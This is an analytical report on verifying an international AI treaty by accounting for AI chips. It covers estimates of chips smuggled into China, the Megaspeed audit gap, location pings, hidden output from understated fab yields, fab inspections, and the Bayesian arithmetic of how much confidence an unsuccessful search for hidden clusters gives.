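Counting chips has produced poor results. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. The median is roughly a third of all the AI compute in China at the time and 3% of the world's. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rented in other countries. Renting them was generally legal until a new US rule closed the loophole in November 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

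Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two simulations. One starts from public allegations, in indictments and news reports, that chips left legitimate supply chains in 2024 and 2025. The allegations cover about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90% of that, one involving servers from the manufacturer Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, so the simulation reduces the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims. It then increases the total to account for undetected smuggling.

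That last step is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that investigators and journalists have detected 25% of the smuggled compute, a figure that draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its range runs from 10% to 80%, though a note in the same report puts the upper end at 60%. If the detected cases came to 200,000 H100e, an 80% detection rate would imply a total of 250,000, and a 10% rate would imply two million. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), compares the problem to an iceberg, where it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of the ice is under water.

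The other simulation estimates how many vendors in China sell restricted chips and multiplies that by how many chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Its median, 700,000 H100e, is higher than the 530,000 from the allegations, but the ranges overlap widely. Epoch AI averages random draws from the two simulations, which makes the combined range narrower than either one's. That range may be somewhat too narrow, because both simulations use some of the same cases and news reports, so their errors are probably not independent.

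Even the published range spans about 1.3 million H100e. That is enough for thirteen clusters of 100,000, any one of which would break the limit in State A's sample certificate.

Two other estimates are similar, as this table shows. The figures are in H100e, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | uses the CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
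| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its headline figure counts chips of all kinds without converting them to H100e. The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for its second simulation.

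Researchers who count only documented cases find far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million. At the same price per chip, those shipments would have held around 440 chips. These findings come to less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate, and C4ADS says they almost certainly understate the true volume. A verifier who relied only on documented cases would have concluded that hardly any chips were missing.

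Trade statistics give larger numbers, but they are hard to interpret. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) notes that China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending. Much of the gap with Taiwan is innocent, because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a Taiwanese server that passes through a third country appears only in China's figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

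Nanos and colleagues, who write for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, still think AI chips make up a meaningful share of the gap, because the average price per unit is too high for ordinary servers. Using private data as well, they conclude that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be very roughly 1.2 to 1.8 million H100e, depending on how efficient the chips are. This total includes chips that arrived in 2026, so it does not contradict Epoch AI's estimate.

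### One company's missing chips

The audit of Megaspeed is the closest thing so far to a real chip balance. According to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia audited it in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000, which left about 50,000, more than a third of the total, unaccounted for. Most of these 50,000 were recent models, and Epoch AI puts their capacity at about 111,000 H100e. The gap in this one company's accounts would have been enough to break State A's limit.

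Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had "counted every one", but Nvidia has not published a number. According to Grunewald, two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited have denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

Other records conflict too. Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but Megaspeed later imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). In November 2026, Megaspeed hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The US Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed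 companies, on November 23, according to Rhodium Group.

A year after the audit, outsiders still cannot tell whether the 50,000 chips were smuggled or sitting in a warehouse that the auditors had not yet visited, because either would produce the same gap. This balance covered a single company with three years of purchases from one main supplier. A balance for a country would have to cover thousands of owners, some of whom have resold their chips or gone bankrupt.

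Nvidia no longer disputes that the wider problem of smuggling exists. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, according to Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He added in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

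### Would a treaty do better?

Supporters of chip accounting can fairly reply that export controls are a poor test of how it would work under a treaty. The United States is trying to track chips into a country that does not want to help, and where selling them is legal. Its enforcement agency is also small, with a total budget of $191 million when CNAS wrote in 2025. At that time, CNAS was still recommending a rule that would require companies to notify the agency whenever they exported or resold a controlled chip.

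Under a treaty, both parties would open their sales records and factories. The verifier could compare the maker's list of serial numbers with the owners' declarations. If a chip appeared on only one list, the verifier would know which chip to ask about and who had last bought it. It could also refuse to accept that a chip had failed until the owner handed over the remains. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at data centers immediately, without new technology, if governments let them in.

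This reply is convincing for new chips. A factory shipping chips under inspection can number every one, and the errors might fall well below the 1 or 2% in State A's example. Chips already sold are a harder problem. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025, most of it sold with no expectation of a full count later. China's share was about two million. To rule out a hidden 100,000, a verifier would have had to account for more than 95% of that share, when perhaps a third of it had been smuggled in. Declaring smuggled chips would be close to confessing, so a treaty might need to offer their owners an amnesty.

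The United States would be no easier to certify. In one of Rhodium Group's scenarios, the compute installed there peaks at seven times the total available to Chinese firms in 2027. The same percentage error would then leave room for seven times as many hidden chips.

A treaty also changes who is likely to cheat. Today most smugglers are businesses, and at least one government is trying to catch them. A state hiding chips from a treaty verifier would control its own customs records and could pressure its companies to alter theirs. The verifier's best protection would be records from abroad. If the chips came from TSMC in Taiwan, for instance, a government in Beijing or Washington could not easily change the factory's production figures. The verifier would not have this protection for chips that the state makes itself, and the number of those chips is also uncertain.

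### Chips that report where they are

An inventory goes out of date as soon as somebody moves a chip, and visiting every site again each month would be expensive. Location verification is meant to keep the inventory current between visits. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, assesses it as a way to enforce export controls. The report judges each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and finds that only physical inspection and timed messages to the chip, or "pings", are good enough.

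Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply to a ping arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in Beijing. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may have been busy. As Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, officials can tell that a chip is no farther away than its intended buyer, but not exactly where it is.

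This precision is more useful for export controls than it would be for a treaty. An American export official wants to know whether a chip is in China, but a treaty verifier would already know which country the chips were in and would want to know whether they were in the declared building. To rule out a hidden hall 50 km away, the reply would have to arrive in about a third of a millisecond, which would probably require a trusted server at or very near every declared site.

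Opinions on the cost have become more cautious. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", perhaps partly because it has a larger system in mind, in which a certified third party runs the servers and inspectors follow up on chips that seem to be in the wrong place. Feldgoise told Tavenner that CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them.

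CSET expects pings to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that the method has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by tiny differences in their hardware instead of by a key, which owners could extract and use to fake replies. They re-identified up to 100% of the chips in small tests, but nobody has tried this on a whole country's stock.

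The most useful part of CSET's plan for a chip balance may be the register, in which a single body would record where each chip is supposed to be, even after it has changed hands several times. Such a record would have settled much of the argument about Megaspeed. Pings would then cheaply confirm that most declared chips were still roughly where they should be, and inspectors could concentrate on the chips that did not respond. Some of those would be broken or switched off. If 2% of a million chips did not respond, inspectors would have 20,000 to look for.

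Pings would do little to reveal older chips, because an owner who is hiding them will not add the software or processor they need to respond. Pings would also miss unregistered chips from any maker that never built in the feature, which could include a state's own manufacturer.

American law may soon require some form of tracking for new chip exports. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the act that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Periodic on-site audits would also satisfy the requirement. Rehman objects that "periodic" need not mean random, so an owner could prepare for each visit. In November, Congress was still negotiating the act as part of the annual defense bill. The requirement would not cover chips that stay in the United States,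 which a treaty verifier would need to track as closely as those in China.

The share of chips that cannot report their location will fall over time. If the world's stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the 22 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025 will make up less than a tenth of the total by the end of 2027. But many of those older chips will still work, and less than half a percent of the 2025 stock would be enough for a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e.

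## What if the state makes its own chips?

When a state makes its own AI chips, the verifier has no foreign seller's records to check and has to start the chip balance from the state's own production figures. China is the main case. Its largest designer of AI chips, Huawei, now relies on another Chinese company, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), to make them. Published estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips.

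### From wafer to working chip

A fabrication plant, or fab, starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. Lithography machines project circuit patterns onto it with light, and other machines etch, coat and inspect it, layer after layer. Workers then cut the wafer into small rectangles called dies. The share of dies that work is the yield. A packaging plant mounts the working dies next to memory and connects them. Most leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which memory makers build by stacking memory dies so that data can move in and out faster.

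Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two large dies. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* estimates that a wafer holds about 80 dies of this size. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging.

| Step | What outsiders can observe | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography and other tools | Foreign makers' sales and service records | Depends heavily on imports |
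| Processing wafers | The building, but not its output | Has its own plants, with mostly foreign tools |
| Sorting good dies from bad | Almost nothing | Has its own plants |
| High-bandwidth memory | Foreign makers' legal sales | Scarce, with domestic output just starting to grow |
| Packaging | Little | Strong, with several large companies |

Foreign records are most useful for tracking chipmaking tools. Export controls have kept the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, out of China, so the Chinese chipmaker SMIC prints its finest patterns in several passes on older machines. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from foreign toolmakers such as the Dutch company ASML. A verifier with those companies' records could estimate the most chips China could have made.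 Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, though Huawei has teams in Shanghai and Shenzhen working on them. If they succeed, the verifier will no longer be able to estimate that upper limit from foreign records.

### How much can hide in the yield?

The output of a fab is a simple product:

good dies = wafers started × dies per wafer × yield

Suppose a hypothetical plant in State A starts 20,000 wafers a month with 60 dies on each, or 14.4 million dies a year. If the verifier believes the yield is 35%, it expects 5.04 million good dies. If the yield is really 40%, the plant makes 5.76 million, and State A can leave the extra 720,000 undeclared without contradicting the verifier's figures.

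If each chip needs two dies and 75% of chips survive packaging, the extra dies would make 270,000 chips. Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei in 2026 imply an average of about 0.59 H100e per chip, which would put the hidden stock at roughly 158,000 H100e. An error of five percentage points at one plant in one year would therefore be enough to put the hidden stock above the 100,000 limit in State A's certificate.

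State A would have a reason to report a low yield, because it could then list good dies as scrap. According to CSIS, some of SMIC's dies work with reduced performance, but outsiders don't know how many, and Huawei's customers have little interest in them. State A might still use such dies in a secret cluster.

Outsiders' uncertainty about SMIC's yield is much larger than five percentage points. CSIS's sources put the yield for Huawei's AI dies at about 20% in early 2025, while the Financial Times reported 40%. CSIS suggests that the higher figure may include imperfect dies.

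Outsiders also don't know how many wafers SMIC uses for AI chips. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate its capacity for its most advanced processes at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and note that only a fairly small share went to AI chips. The same production lines also make phone processors. If SMIC moved 1% of that capacity from phones to 910C dies, it would gain between 86,000 and 173,000 good dies a year, depending on which yield estimate is right.

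Inspectors can roughly check a reported yield against the yield of smaller dies made on the same line. Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, so a larger die is more likely to contain one, and yield drops exponentially with die size. Epoch AI gives the example of a line where 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work, but only about 12% of 800 mm² dies would. The same calculation gives 35% for dies of about 400 mm², the size in Huawei's newer Ascend 950. If State A reported 10% for such dies, inspectors would have good reason to question it. But if only half the phone dies worked, the expected yield for the 400 mm² dies would fall to 13%, and 10% would be plausible. CSIS's sources put SMIC's yield on phone processors between 50 and 70%, so in practice this test would catch a state only if it understated its yield by a lot.

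### How many AI chips does China make?

The estimates for Huawei differ partly because they count different things.

The lowest estimate of Huawei's output comes from US officials, who told Congress that the company could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Patel and colleagues call that number "significantly off the mark" and estimate 805,000. Bloomberg's sources put 2026 output at about 600,000 910C chips, roughly twice as many as in 2025, and as many as 1.6 million dies for all models. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* repeats these figures.

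| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US officials | At most 200,000 chips | – |
| Bloomberg's sources | About 300,000 (910C only) | About 600,000 (910C only), or up to 1.6 million dies for all models |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 chips | 250,000–300,000 chips, using only Chinese HBM |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 chips | 1.5 million chips (880,000 H100e) |

Some of the disagreement is about units, since Bloomberg counts dies and Epoch AI counts chips. At two dies per chip, Bloomberg's 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 chips, while Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips would need about 3 million dies. According to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, Bloomberg's figure also includes dies Huawei already had in stock as well as forecast production, and it depends on Huawei's own guesses about yield.

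Memory explains more of the difference. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out of foreign HBM by the end of the year, and China's main memory maker, CXMT, to supply enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026. Epoch AI's figure for Chinese HBM is almost the same, enough for about 240,000 chips. Its total is far higher because it also includes 430,000 chips that use old stocks and memory smuggled in 2025, 80,000 that use memory smuggled in 2026, and 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, a new model that probably uses a slower and more common kind of memory. A verifier who assumed that every chip needed HBM, and counted only HBM made by Chinese companies, would have missed more than four-fifths of the Huawei chips in that total.

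The smuggled part is especially uncertain. Epoch AI infers it from unusual jumps in the monthly revenue of two Samsung memory distributors, and calls the result "highly speculative". Even the state of China's memory industry is disputed. The House committee's 2026 report says that CXMT has not begun mass-producing HBM and that China has virtually no domestic supply.

Production time also makes the annual totals less precise. SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, while TSMC takes about three for similar chips, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware. A wafer that SMIC starts in June therefore becomes a chip the following year.

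Other Chinese companies also make AI chips. Cambricon, which competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers, was aiming for 500,000 in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestic AI compute production, which would make the national total for 2026 roughly 1.1 million H100e.

Epoch AI's figure for Huawei in 2026 seems the best of those available. It is the most recent, it shows where the memory for each chip model would come from, and it matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. Epoch AI also agrees with Patel and colleagues about 2025, but this is weaker support because it takes several inputs from their firm, SemiAnalysis.

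These estimates were made to compare China with the United States, and they are precise enough for that. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) puts Chinese output at 1 to 4% of American production in 2025 and 1 to 2% in 2026. Epoch AI puts Huawei's compute output in 2026 below 4% of Nvidia's, and at 6% at most. The difference between 4 and 6% doesn't change which country is ahead, but it matters to a treaty verifier, because 2% of Nvidia's estimated output is about 460,000 H100e, more than four times the limit in State A's certificate.

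Output is likely to grow. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months and admitted that supply could not keep up. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM alone could support about 1 million H100e a year from Huawei by 2028. Under optimistic assumptions about China's memory industry, that would rise to between 12 and 18 million in 2030. At 12 million a year, a 1% error would exceed State A's limit.

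### The dies that Huawei got from TSMC

Some of Huawei's chips contain dies made by TSMC rather than SMIC, even though the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. According to the House committee, researchers found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B in October 2024. TSMC had made nearly three million of these dies for Sophgo, a Chinese design company that ordered them as its own product and passed them to Huawei.

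Government officials told CSIS that Huawei had received more than 2 million dies, while Patel and colleagues estimate more than 2.9 million. IFP estimates over three million for Chinese firms overall. The extra 900,000 dies in Patel and colleagues' estimate would make about 340,000 more 910C chips after packaging losses. IFP's comparison of the 910C with Nvidia's chips implies that each is worth about three quarters of an H100, so they would add roughly 250,000 H100e.

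The verifier should be able to establish from TSMC's own records how many dies left Taiwan, an advantage it would not have with SMIC. But those records listed the wrong customer, so the verifier could not tell from them who had the dies.

Loose dies are also easy to store. At 80 to a wafer, 2.9 million dies come to about 36,000 wafers, which would fit in one large room and need no power or cooling. Most of them are probably in finished chips by now, because Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up the stock by mid-2026. Inspectors would have to look for those chips in data centers across China.

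Huawei built up its memory stock in much the same way. News that the United States planned to restrict HBM leaked in August 2024, but the government didn't announce the rules until December. Samsung then shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China in the month between the announcement and the full compliance deadline, according to Patel and colleagues. They estimate China's total stock at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. An AI treaty would probably take much longer than four months to negotiate, and a state that planned to cheat could use that time to stockpile memory before the opening inventory.

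### Is a secret factory the weak point?

A hidden fab seems like the most dangerous gap in chip accounting, because none of its output would appear in the balance. At the rates in State A's example, a secret line could produce 100,000 H100e in a year from about 19,000 wafers, or 1,600 a month. That monthly volume is only about 3.5% of the capacity that Patel and colleagues estimated for SMIC.

But State A could get the same number of dies by understating the yield at its existing plant by a little over three percentage points. It would need no new building, tools or staff. A government would prefer to build a second plant in secret only if it were very worried about inspectors at the known one.

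A new chip fab would be hard to hide. Baker notes that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each report fewer than 20 modern fabs. A new one needs clean rooms, hundreds of specialized machines, and people who know how to run them. The machines come from a handful of companies that also supply spare parts and repairs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult", and that rules with whistleblower programs might be enough to detect it. A small secret production line would probably have poor yields, because engineers improve a process by running many wafers through it.

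The more realistic danger is that a known plant does something other than what its owner says. According to CSIS's sources, two Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, told American suppliers they would make only older types of chip, but bought more equipment than they needed to serve their customers. In late 2024 and early 2025, some of it moved to SMIC's advanced plant in Shanghai, along with tools from a Huawei fab in Dongguan. Satellite images would not have shown anything unusual about either building.

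It can also be unclear who owns a fab. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei runs several fabs through other companies, and cite reports that their combined output could overtake SMIC's in 2026. The House committee points to Huali Microelectronics, which was reportedly preparing an advanced line at its existing fab in Shanghai, although the plant was not on the US Entity List. Analysts knew these buildings existed but were unsure who controlled them or what they would make. A verifier therefore has to visit fabs that supposedly make only older chips, at least if their machines could make newer ones. ASML's older machines can make advanced dies if the owner accepts higher costs and lower output.

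For China in 2026, uncertain output at known plants and chip stocks built up before any agreement look like larger gaps than a secret factory. That could change if China learned to make all its own chipmaking tools, because a verifier could then no longer look for a hidden fab in foreign suppliers' order books.

### What inspectors at a fab would count

Wasil and colleagues propose inspecting chip plants, or stationing inspectors there permanently, to establish how many chips a plant makes and of what kind. Baker describes how inspectors might do this. Instruments on the machines, or on their power supply, would record how much the plant processes. Inspectors would compare this record with the plant's purchases of wafers and chemicals, and would check everything that leaves the plant. They would also compare the building with its floor plan to look for hidden rooms.

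Counting wafers is relatively easy. Each one passes through the same machines many times, so a plant would find it hard to keep thousands of them out of the record. But inspectors would also have to count unfinished wafers. If State A's plant took eight months to make a chip, as SMIC does, it would have about 160,000 unfinished wafers at any time. At a 40% yield, these would produce 3.8 million good dies.

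Yield is harder to verify because the plant produces the test results itself. Inspectors could pick finished wafers at random and have the dies tested on equipment they trust. In State A's plant, 100 wafers would provide 6,000 dies, enough to measure a yield of about 40% to within roughly 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. That would reduce the possible hidden output from 158,000 H100e to about 38,000. In practice, defects cluster and yields drift over the year, so inspectors would need more wafers and would have to take them every month. Still, the yield problem seems solvable if inspectors have access to the plant. The plant would also have to destroy its rejected dies in front of them, or someone could salvage the usable ones.

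An inventory of tools would help catch the kind of move that CSIS describes. Inspectors could record the serial number of every lithography machine and check that any machine that left one fab had arrived at another. They would also need to look inside the machines. According to the House committee, Chinese fabs have upgraded older ASML machines with second-hand parts, which raises what a plant can make without adding a machine to the inventory.

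Memory and packaging offer a second count, which should match the first. A 910C uses eight stacks of HBM, so a packaging company that received 800,000 stacks and reported only 60,000 chips would have to explain the other 320,000. The comparison is weaker for the 950PR, whose memory is probably closer to the kind that phones use. Smugglers have also disguised HBM by mounting it on chips that don't work, according to Patel and colleagues, so inspectors would need to ask about imports of finished chips as well as memory.

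Inspectors could also open a few finished chips, which is how researchers learned where Huawei's dies came from. If State A declared that all its chips contained domestic parts, but a random sample contained TSMC dies and Samsung memory, the verifier would know the declaration had left out an older stock.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs as highly feasible within a year. Tracking the parts and raw materials that fabs use would take one to three years, and the raw materials may not be specific enough to AI chips to be worth tracking. Most of these ratings are low-confidence, and they assume political will like that after the September 11 attacks. Baker thinks instruments on the fabs' machines could be part of a system with at least a 90% chance of detecting secret production. But his cost estimate assumes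 that inspectors can measure output without stopping production, and the cost could be much higher if they can't.

Access is the largest obstacle. Under today's export controls, American officials who want to check a tool in China need permission from the Chinese government. Getting it can take weeks or months, and a plant could move many machines during the wait. Chinese security staff also escort the officials when they visit. Chipmakers everywhere treat their yields and methods as trade secrets, and China would suspect American inspectors of studying SMIC's methods to design better sanctions.

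### The United States, Taiwan and states without fabs

The United States gets most of its AI chips from Taiwan, so TSMC's records would provide an outside count. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make much of the memory, so their records would provide a second count. Scale is again a difficulty, because one percent of the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026 is 230,000, and that excludes chips that Google and others design for themselves. The United States also has advanced fabs, including Intel's and a TSMC plant in Arizona, and these would need the same inspections as SMIC's.

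China might not accept the Taiwanese records in any case. A verifier wants records from a party with no reason to help the inspected state, but Taiwan depends on the United States for its defense and so has a reason to help it. Inspectors at TSMC would have to include people China trusts, or at least let such people check the count.

Taiwan's own certificate would depend mainly on exports. TSMC makes far more AI chips than Taiwan uses, so the verifier would have to match each shipment with a buyer's declaration. TSMC has a commercial reason to count its chips accurately, because customers pay for what they receive. The Sophgo case suggests that inspectors should focus on finding out who the customers really are.

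Most states have no plant that can make AI chips, so yield does not matter and the verifier needs only import records, the opening inventory and a check on smuggling. A country like the United Arab Emirates, which has huge data centers but no advanced chip plant, would be much easier to account for than China if the countries selling it chips shared their sales records with the verifier.

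## How can confidence in an unsuccessful search be calculated?

A verifier can use Bayes' rule to calculate confidence in an unsuccessful search from the prior probability p that the state has a hidden program and the detection probability d, the chance that the search would have found such a program if there was one. The calculation is simple, but estimating d is much harder because no international verifier has ever searched a country for AI chips that its government was trying to hide.

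### From prior to posterior

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 states like State A hide more than 100,000 H100e. A verifier that knows only this should give each state a 10% prior probability of cheating. If it searches all 1,000 states with a detection probability of 80%, it catches 80 of the cheaters, misses 20, and finds nothing in the 900 honest states. Of the 920 states with a clean result, 20, or about 2%, are cheating.

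In symbols, the cheaters who escape are p(1 − d) of all the states, and the states with a clean result are 1 − pd, so:

posterior = p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

An analyst who starts with a 50% prior that a state is cheating gets a different answer from the same search. Of 1,000 such states, 500 cheat and the search misses 100 of them, so 600 have a clean result and 17% of those are cheating. The analyst can therefore be only 83% confident that a state with a clean result is not cheating, and State A's sample certificate requires 90%. This analyst would refuse to sign it and the one with the 10% prior would sign, although both reasoned correctly from their priors.

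The two analysts' disagreement is easier to see in odds. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 10% is odds of 1 to 9. An empty search multiplies any prior odds by 1 − d, so a search with d = 0.8 cuts both analysts' odds to a fifth of what they were. They can agree about the search and still disagree about State A. A suspicious government would therefore learn more from the verifier's estimate of d than from its verdict, because it could apply d to its own prior.

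| Prior | Posterior if d = 50% | If d = 80% | If d = 95% | d needed for 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2% | 0.6% | None |
| 25% | 14% | 6% | 2% | 67% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 5% | 89% |
| 80% | 67% | 44% | 17% | 97% |

In the top row, a verifier who starts at 10% could issue the certificate without searching at all. No one would want that from a treaty, so the parties would presumably set a minimum for d as well as for the final confidence. The bottom row is probably closer to how the United States and China would regard each other, and in that row even a 95% search is not enough to issue the certificate.

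Nobody has good data on the prior, p, either. Baker's count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons as non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives a base rate of about 4%, but this is an average across states as different as Iraq and Kiribati. The prior also depends on d, since a government that expects to get caught is less likely to cheat. Those that cheat anyway will tend to have found a good hiding place, so d is lower than average for them.

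The formula assumes that an honest state always gets a clean result, but in chip accounting an honest state can fail because of errors in its records. In the earlier example, the combined error in State A's chip balance was about 46,000 H100e. If the verifier passes any gap of up to 30,000, a state hiding 100,000 would pass about 6% of the time and an honest state about 74% of the time. A pass therefore divides the odds that the state is hiding 100,000 by about 12, which lowers a prior probability of 50% to 8%. That would be low enough for the certificate if the errors were random, but a state that controls its own factories' records can choose what errors they contain.

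### Combining methods

Searching by several methods can raise d. Suppose satellite analysis, interviews and chip accounting each have a 50% chance of exposing a hidden cluster. If their failures are independent, all three fail one time in eight, and the combined d is 87.5%. If all three found nothing, a 50% prior that a hidden cluster exists would fall to 11%.

But suppose there is also a 20% chance that something defeats all three at once. Perhaps an official at the verification body is selling its plans to State A. The combined d is then 0.8 × 87.5%, or 70%, and the same prior falls only to 23%. (This takes 50% as each method's success rate when nobody is leaking. If the 50% already allowed for the leak, the combined figure would be 76%.)

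The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, required this kind of calculation. The aircraft carried two flight recorders, each with a beacon that sends out pulses of sound. Ships listened for about a month and heard nothing. In 2011, analysts at the American firm Metron had to decide how much this silence lowered the probability that the wreck was in the area the ships had covered. They gave each beacon an 80% chance of surviving the crash, and the ships a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within range, so the chance of hearing any one beacon was 72%. If the two beacons were independent, the chance of hearing at least one would be 92%. But the recorders sat close together in the tail, and a crash that broke one beacon would probably break the other, so the second might add almost nothing. The analysts settled on a 77% chance of hearing at least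 one.

Searchers found the wreck that April, inside the area where the ships had listened for the beacons. Both had apparently failed. If the analysts had assumed independence and used 92%, they would have given that area an even lower probability.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, which they call "largely independent":

- security features built into AI chips
- network taps that intercept data passing between chips
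- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer is meant to be able to verify compliance by itself once fully built. If each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, six independent layers would together have about a 98% chance of exposing it.

That figure is too high for undeclared sites, which the three technical layers do not cover. Those layers would help mainly by making declared sites harder to misuse, and perhaps by revealing that some registered chips had gone missing. To find undeclared sites, verifiers would have to rely mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Counting only these three layers, at 50% each, the total falls back to 87.5%.

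These three layers also share a weakness. Whistleblower programs and interviews both fail if the state's accomplices keep the secret. A state that chose 200 loyal engineers, paid them well and housed them on a military base would weaken both layers at once. Foreign spies would also find it harder to recruit from this group. Intelligence agencies could still intercept messages and break into computers, so intelligence is probably the most independent of the three layers. Its findings are also the hardest for a third party to check.

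The taps and the sensors share at least one dependency. Their data would have to be analyzed confidentially, and Baker and colleagues expect this to need small computing clusters that both sides trust. Anyone who secretly gained control of those clusters might defeat both layers. The features built into chips have a different weak point, because the verifier has to trust the company that made the chip.

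If there is a 20% chance of a common failure that defeats every layer, three layers with a 50% chance of detection each give a combined chance of 70%, six give 79%, and even a hundred give no more than 80%. After the first few layers, a verifier therefore gains more by reducing the chance of a common failure than by adding methods. This is why a foreign factory's sales records are valuable: the loyalty of State A's engineers doesn't affect them.

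### Visiting a sample of sites

If the verifier has a list of buildings where chips could be, it doesn't have to visit them all. Suppose that k buildings on a long list contain undeclared chips, and inspectors visit a randomly chosen fraction f of the list. They miss any one of the k with probability 1 − f, so:

chance of hitting at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If there are five violating sites, inspectors need to visit about 37% of the list for a 90% chance of finding at least one, because the chance of missing all five is 0.63⁵, or about 0.1. The team in the earlier example, which needed nearly ten years to inspect all 5,000 buildings, could do this in about three and a half.

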